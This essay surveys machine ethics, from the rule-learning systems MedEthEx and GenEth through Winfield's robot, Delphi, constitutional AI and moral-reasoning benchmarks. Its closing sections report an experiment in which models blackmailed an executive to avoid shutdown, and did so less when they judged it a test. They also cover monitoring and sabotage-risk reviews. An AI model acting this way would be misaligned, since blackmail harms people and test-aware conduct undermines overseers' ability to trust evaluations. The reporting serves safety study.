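Their program MedEthEx advises on a single dilemma, whether a health professional should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The user answers questions about the case, and the program converts the answers into a score for each duty under each action, from −2 if the action seriously violates the duty to +2 if it satisfies the duty as fully as possible.

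In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. His long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication.

| Action | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The ethicists say to accept the patient's decision, because it is fully his own and concerns his own body. Adding up the scores would instead favor trying again, which totals +3, over accepting, which totals −2.

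Giving the duties different weights doesn't help either. Let $h$, $g$ and $a$ be positive weights for preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The antibiotic case requires $3a > 4h + 4g$. In another case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself he doesn't have cancer. The ethicists would try again to change his mind, which, given the scores, requires $2h + 2g > 2a$, or $4h + 4g > 4a$. Together these give $3a > 4a$, which is impossible.

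MedEthEx therefore learns thresholds instead of weights. It searches for conditions that hold whenever the ethicists prefer one action to another and never hold the other way round. Let $\Delta h$, $\Delta g$ and $\Delta a$ be the differences between two actions' scores on the three duties. After four training cases, the program preferred an action to its alternative if at least one of these lines was true:

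$$
\begin{aligned}
&\Delta a \ge 3\\
&\Delta h \ge -1,\quad \Delta g \ge -3,\quad \Delta a \ge -1\\
&\Delta h \ge 1,\quad \Delta a \ge -2\\
&\Delta g \ge 3,\quad \Delta a \ge -2
\end{aligned}
$$

Accepting the antibiotic refusal satisfies the top line, because $\Delta a$ is 3. Now suppose the patient refuses only because he has heard a false rumour that the drug is unsafe. His decision is no longer fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2. Trying again now has differences of +4, +4 and −2, which satisfy both bottom lines, while accepting satisfies none, so the advice changes to trying again.

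Under the rule, the professional should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy), and the professional should accept the refusal in 11 and challenge it in 7. Anderson and colleagues point out that the rule treats harm as more serious than lost benefit, as Ross did, although nobody programmed that in.

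MedEthEx produced a real result without anything close to human-level AI, though a person could have filled in all 18 answers in an afternoon. It left the difficult part to the user, who had to listen to a frightened patient's explanation and judge whether the decision was really the patient's own.

### Learning the duties as well

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a successor, GenEth, that builds its list in conversation with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and gives the right answer. If two cases have the same scores on these features but opposite answers, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to add a feature or a finer scale that distinguishes them.

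One of GenEth's subjects was when a car should take control from its driver. It used six cases to learn a rule with five alternative conditions. An action satisfies one condition if it does better at keeping the car in its lane, and another if it does better at preventing harm to people. If a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child, forcing the driver back would satisfy the first condition and leaving the driver alone would satisfy the second, so the rule recommends both. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases are too few and that more would refine the rule. Adding the case of the child would fix this fault, but somebody would have to think of that case first.

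To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 questions from four subjects. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. The Andersons would leave such disputed decisions to people.

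Susan Anderson also answers Wallach's worry that a machine must first recognise when a situation is morally significant. In the 2021 discussion by Anderson and colleagues, she argues that it never has to, because it can apply its ethical principle to everything it does, however trivial. But the machine still has the harder problem of working out how much harm each action would do, and it can do that only if it notices the child.

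### A robot with two people to save

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that it used to predict the effects of its actions (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014, *Towards an Ethical Robot*). Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger each posed to everyone present.

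Suppose the robot and a person are both heading for a hole. On a scale where 0 is safe and 10 is fatal, the engine might produce these scores:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses whatever is least dangerous for the person, which here means risking a collision. In the experiment, a second robot that could not detect the hole took the person's place. The ethical robot intercepted it in every run.

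The team then added a third robot, also heading for the hole. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that, over 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one of the other two robots in 16 runs and both in 3. In the remaining 14 it saved neither, although there was clearly time to save one. It would start towards one robot, switch to the other almost immediately, and lose too much time to reach either.

The robot failed because it made a fresh decision every half second and nothing made it stick to the last one. Its values were adequate, at least for this task. Winfield had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. If the robot had picked one at random and kept going, it would probably have saved at least one nearly every time. A reader of the post pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots break ties this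 way. In the 2021 discussion, Michael Anderson similarly advises choosing either of two duties if they are still too close to call when time runs out.

The experiment also made perception much easier than in real life. The hole was virtual, an overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the simulation ran on a laptop. Judging actions by their consequences suited this design because a simulation can estimate them. Winfield explains in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. He also told the magazine Elektor that people can choose whether to behave ethically, while his robots are hard-wired to behave as they do.

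### Delphi and 1.7 million judgements

MedEthEx and GenEth learned from a handful of ethicists. By 2021 Susan Anderson had come to accept that the public should also have a say, at least about what driverless cars should do when someone may die. That year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington went much further with Delphi, a language model trained on ordinary people's moral judgements.

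Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the fullest account. They combined existing collections into 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, and built Delphi by training a language model on them that already had extra training in common sense. Users type in a situation and get a short verdict. Delphi's verdicts are that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

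Delphi's verdicts matched people's 92.8% of the time on situations held back from training. GPT-4, a leading general model of 2023, matched them 79.5% of the time without examples. Jiang and colleagues see this gap as a sign that models need explicit moral teaching. That is probably part of the explanation, but Delphi had also learned how these particular people label situations. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% after seeing a few worked examples, which can't have taught it much morality.

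Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples, fewer than two thousand. Training on the rest added about six percentage points. So the underlying model must already have learned most of what it needed from ordinary text. The Andersons could not have built Delphi in 2006, however hard they had worked on the ethics, because nobody had a good enough language model to start from.

Delphi's failures were easy to find. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors to the public website soon got racist and sexist verdicts, and some that approved of genocide. A disclaimer appeared on the site within days.

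Jiang and colleagues later measured the bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to form statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, most often those about poor or homeless people and people from places in conflict. When they changed "have" to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore describe how the world treats people rather than how it should. Delphi's answers also reflected little knowledge of other cultures. For example, it classed eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

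One attempt to repair Delphi brought back written rules. Delphi had given a neutral verdict on mass genocide for the greater good. A hybrid version breaks such a phrase into parts, gets Delphi's verdict on each, and adds verdicts from ten general rules such as "do not kill". It then discards the verdicts that fit worst with the others. The hybrid gave a negative verdict on the genocide example. It was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on questions designed to make Delphi fail and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones.

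### Whether morality has an average

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) think greater accuracy would not solve the problem. They compare Delphi to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close because the ox had a true weight and the errors cancelled out. A moral question has no such measurable answer. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and averaging their opinions would reproduce the prejudice.

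Their point about averages follows from how such models learn. Delphi's training penalises wrong probabilities, just as pre-training does, so the best possible model gives each judgement a probability equal to the share of people asked who made it. If 60% think something is wrong and 40% think it's fine, the model can represent that split exactly, but a user who sees only the verdict "It's wrong" won't learn that 40% disagreed. Delphi's designers could have dealt with part of the objection by showing the split.

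Predicting what people think also differs from deciding what is right. Delphi's creators presented it as a description of people's morals. Talat and colleagues reply that a system which outputs "you shouldn't" is giving an instruction, whatever its makers intended. They also worry about accountability, because the crowdworkers who supplied the judgements have no control over new verdicts and the model can't be held responsible. They add that some of the training data isn't about morality. For example, Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad".

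The 2025 paper, whose authors now include the philosopher Regina Rini, accepts much of this and says that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on daily decisions. It justifies combining people's judgements with principles by appealing to John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgements of cases to fit each other until the two agree. The Andersons had used the same method for MedEthEx. But Rawls meant it for people who can argue and change their minds, and a vote among conflicting verdicts is a poor substitute for that process.

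Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that, like seat belts, are safe without making moral judgements. This is good advice for a pill dispenser, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because people ask it whether to leave a marriage or report a colleague, and even a refusal to answer can affect what they do.

### Training language models on preferences and principles

Developers of chatbots also learn from people's judgements, but they ask a different question. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A separate model then learns to give each answer a score $r$, so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

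$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, people prefer A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This works well for tone and obvious harms, but less well when people can't tell which answer is better, because the chatbot can then get a high score by sounding confident or flattering them.

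In 2022 Anthropic replaced many of these human comparisons with written principles, a method it called constitutional AI. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle, and rewrites it. A model then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace people's.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 gives more space to reasons than to rules. Anthropic hopes that a model which understands the reasons will cope better with situations nobody foresaw. It wants Claude to weigh most considerations against one another, but it also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. When priorities conflict, Claude should generally put not undermining human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement, because training might give a model bad values without anyone noticing,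 including the model.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, puts more weight on who gave an instruction. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. A business can tell the model to discuss only cooking, for example, but it can't remove OpenAI's basic limits. This ranking settles many conflicts without any moral theory, though the model still has to judge whether a request is harmful.

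### What carried over from the early systems

The Andersons' most lasting idea is probably that a machine should weigh several duties, none of which always overrides the others. Anthropic's constitution works in much the same way outside its absolute limits. Later systems also learn from agreed cases, on a vastly larger scale, and combine cases with general principles. None of these ideas depended on a particular kind of program, which supports Toby Ord's advice to spend early effort on direction and leave the details for later.

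MedEthEx makes its decisions with a readable rule, and anyone can trace a piece of its advice to one line of the rule and then to the case that produced that line. Developers use a written constitution to train a model, but the model's weights produce the answer, so nobody can trace it to one line of the constitution in the same way. Written principles have therefore not provided the guarantee that Michael Anderson wanted.

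The early researchers also expected each machine to work in one area, where the list of relevant features would be short. Chatbots deal with almost any subject, so no team can list the features in advance, let alone check every combination.

Language models can read a patient's own words and suggest how autonomous the refusal is, which is the ability MedEthEx lacked most. A hospital could use a model to propose the scores, have a nurse check them, and leave the decision to a rule that everyone can read. An error in the scores would still lead to the wrong advice. The Andersons' method for weighing duties was ready about fifteen years before machines could read patients' words this way, and that ability did not require human-level AI.

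### Testing reasons as well as verdicts

Most tests of language models' morals resemble Delphi's. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully prepared scenarios. Such tests may miss much of the reasoning that real use demands, because whoever writes a scenario about a doctor choosing between honesty and kindness has already picked out what matters. A real patient might mention it in the middle of an unrelated complaint, and the model would have to notice it.

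In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov and colleagues scored six leading models on whether they identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a coherent judgement and recognised when they needed more information. The models generally did better than people without training in philosophy on standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than those people on new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details.

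This matches Jonathan Dancy's view that the hard part of moral judgement is seeing which details matter. It also suggests that models are less capable than their scores on tidy scenarios imply. The tested models are more than a year old, though, and newer ones are much better at finding relevant details in long texts, so the gap may have shrunk.

*MoReBench* (2025) also examines reasoning. Experts wrote over 23,000 criteria for its 1,000 scenarios, listing what a good answer should consider or avoid. Models' scores on mathematics and programming tests did not predict their scores on MoReBench. If that still holds, the major progress in mathematics during 2026 is weak evidence of similar progress in moral reasoning. The criteria do not require one correct verdict, because two people can reach opposite conclusions and both reason well. They still depend on experts agreeing about what is relevant,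 much as GenEth did.

### From good answers to dependable conduct

A model that reasons well about a dilemma may still behave badly when it faces one. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which models worked as email agents at a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail the executive, often after acknowledging in their reasoning that this was wrong. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

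The scenario was designed to leave few other options, and newer models may behave better, as Astra did in OpenAI's hacking test. But if models behave better when a task looks like a test, good test results could overstate how well they behave in real use. A model that is better at reasoning may also be better at recognising tests.

Even a model that never noticed it was being tested would need many tests. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$, so a perfect score on GenEth's 28 questions would be compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. To show that a model causes serious harm less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million tests that closely resemble real work, all without a failure. Nobody has that many realistic tests of situations in which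 a model could do great damage.

Developers therefore have to argue from several kinds of evidence, including how capable a model is and how closely they monitor it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did this for the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer. They judged that there was a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe.

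A year later, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In October, METR examined the claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Based on unpublished examples, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

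METR assessed catastrophic risk, not whether Claude gives good moral advice or treats users decently, and Claude may do both. The review also does not show that training on a constitution has failed. The training may have worked very well without anyone being able to prove it. But a developer that could show that its models reliably behave morally would not have to rely so heavily on their being too weak to cause a catastrophe, which will become less reassuring as the models improve.
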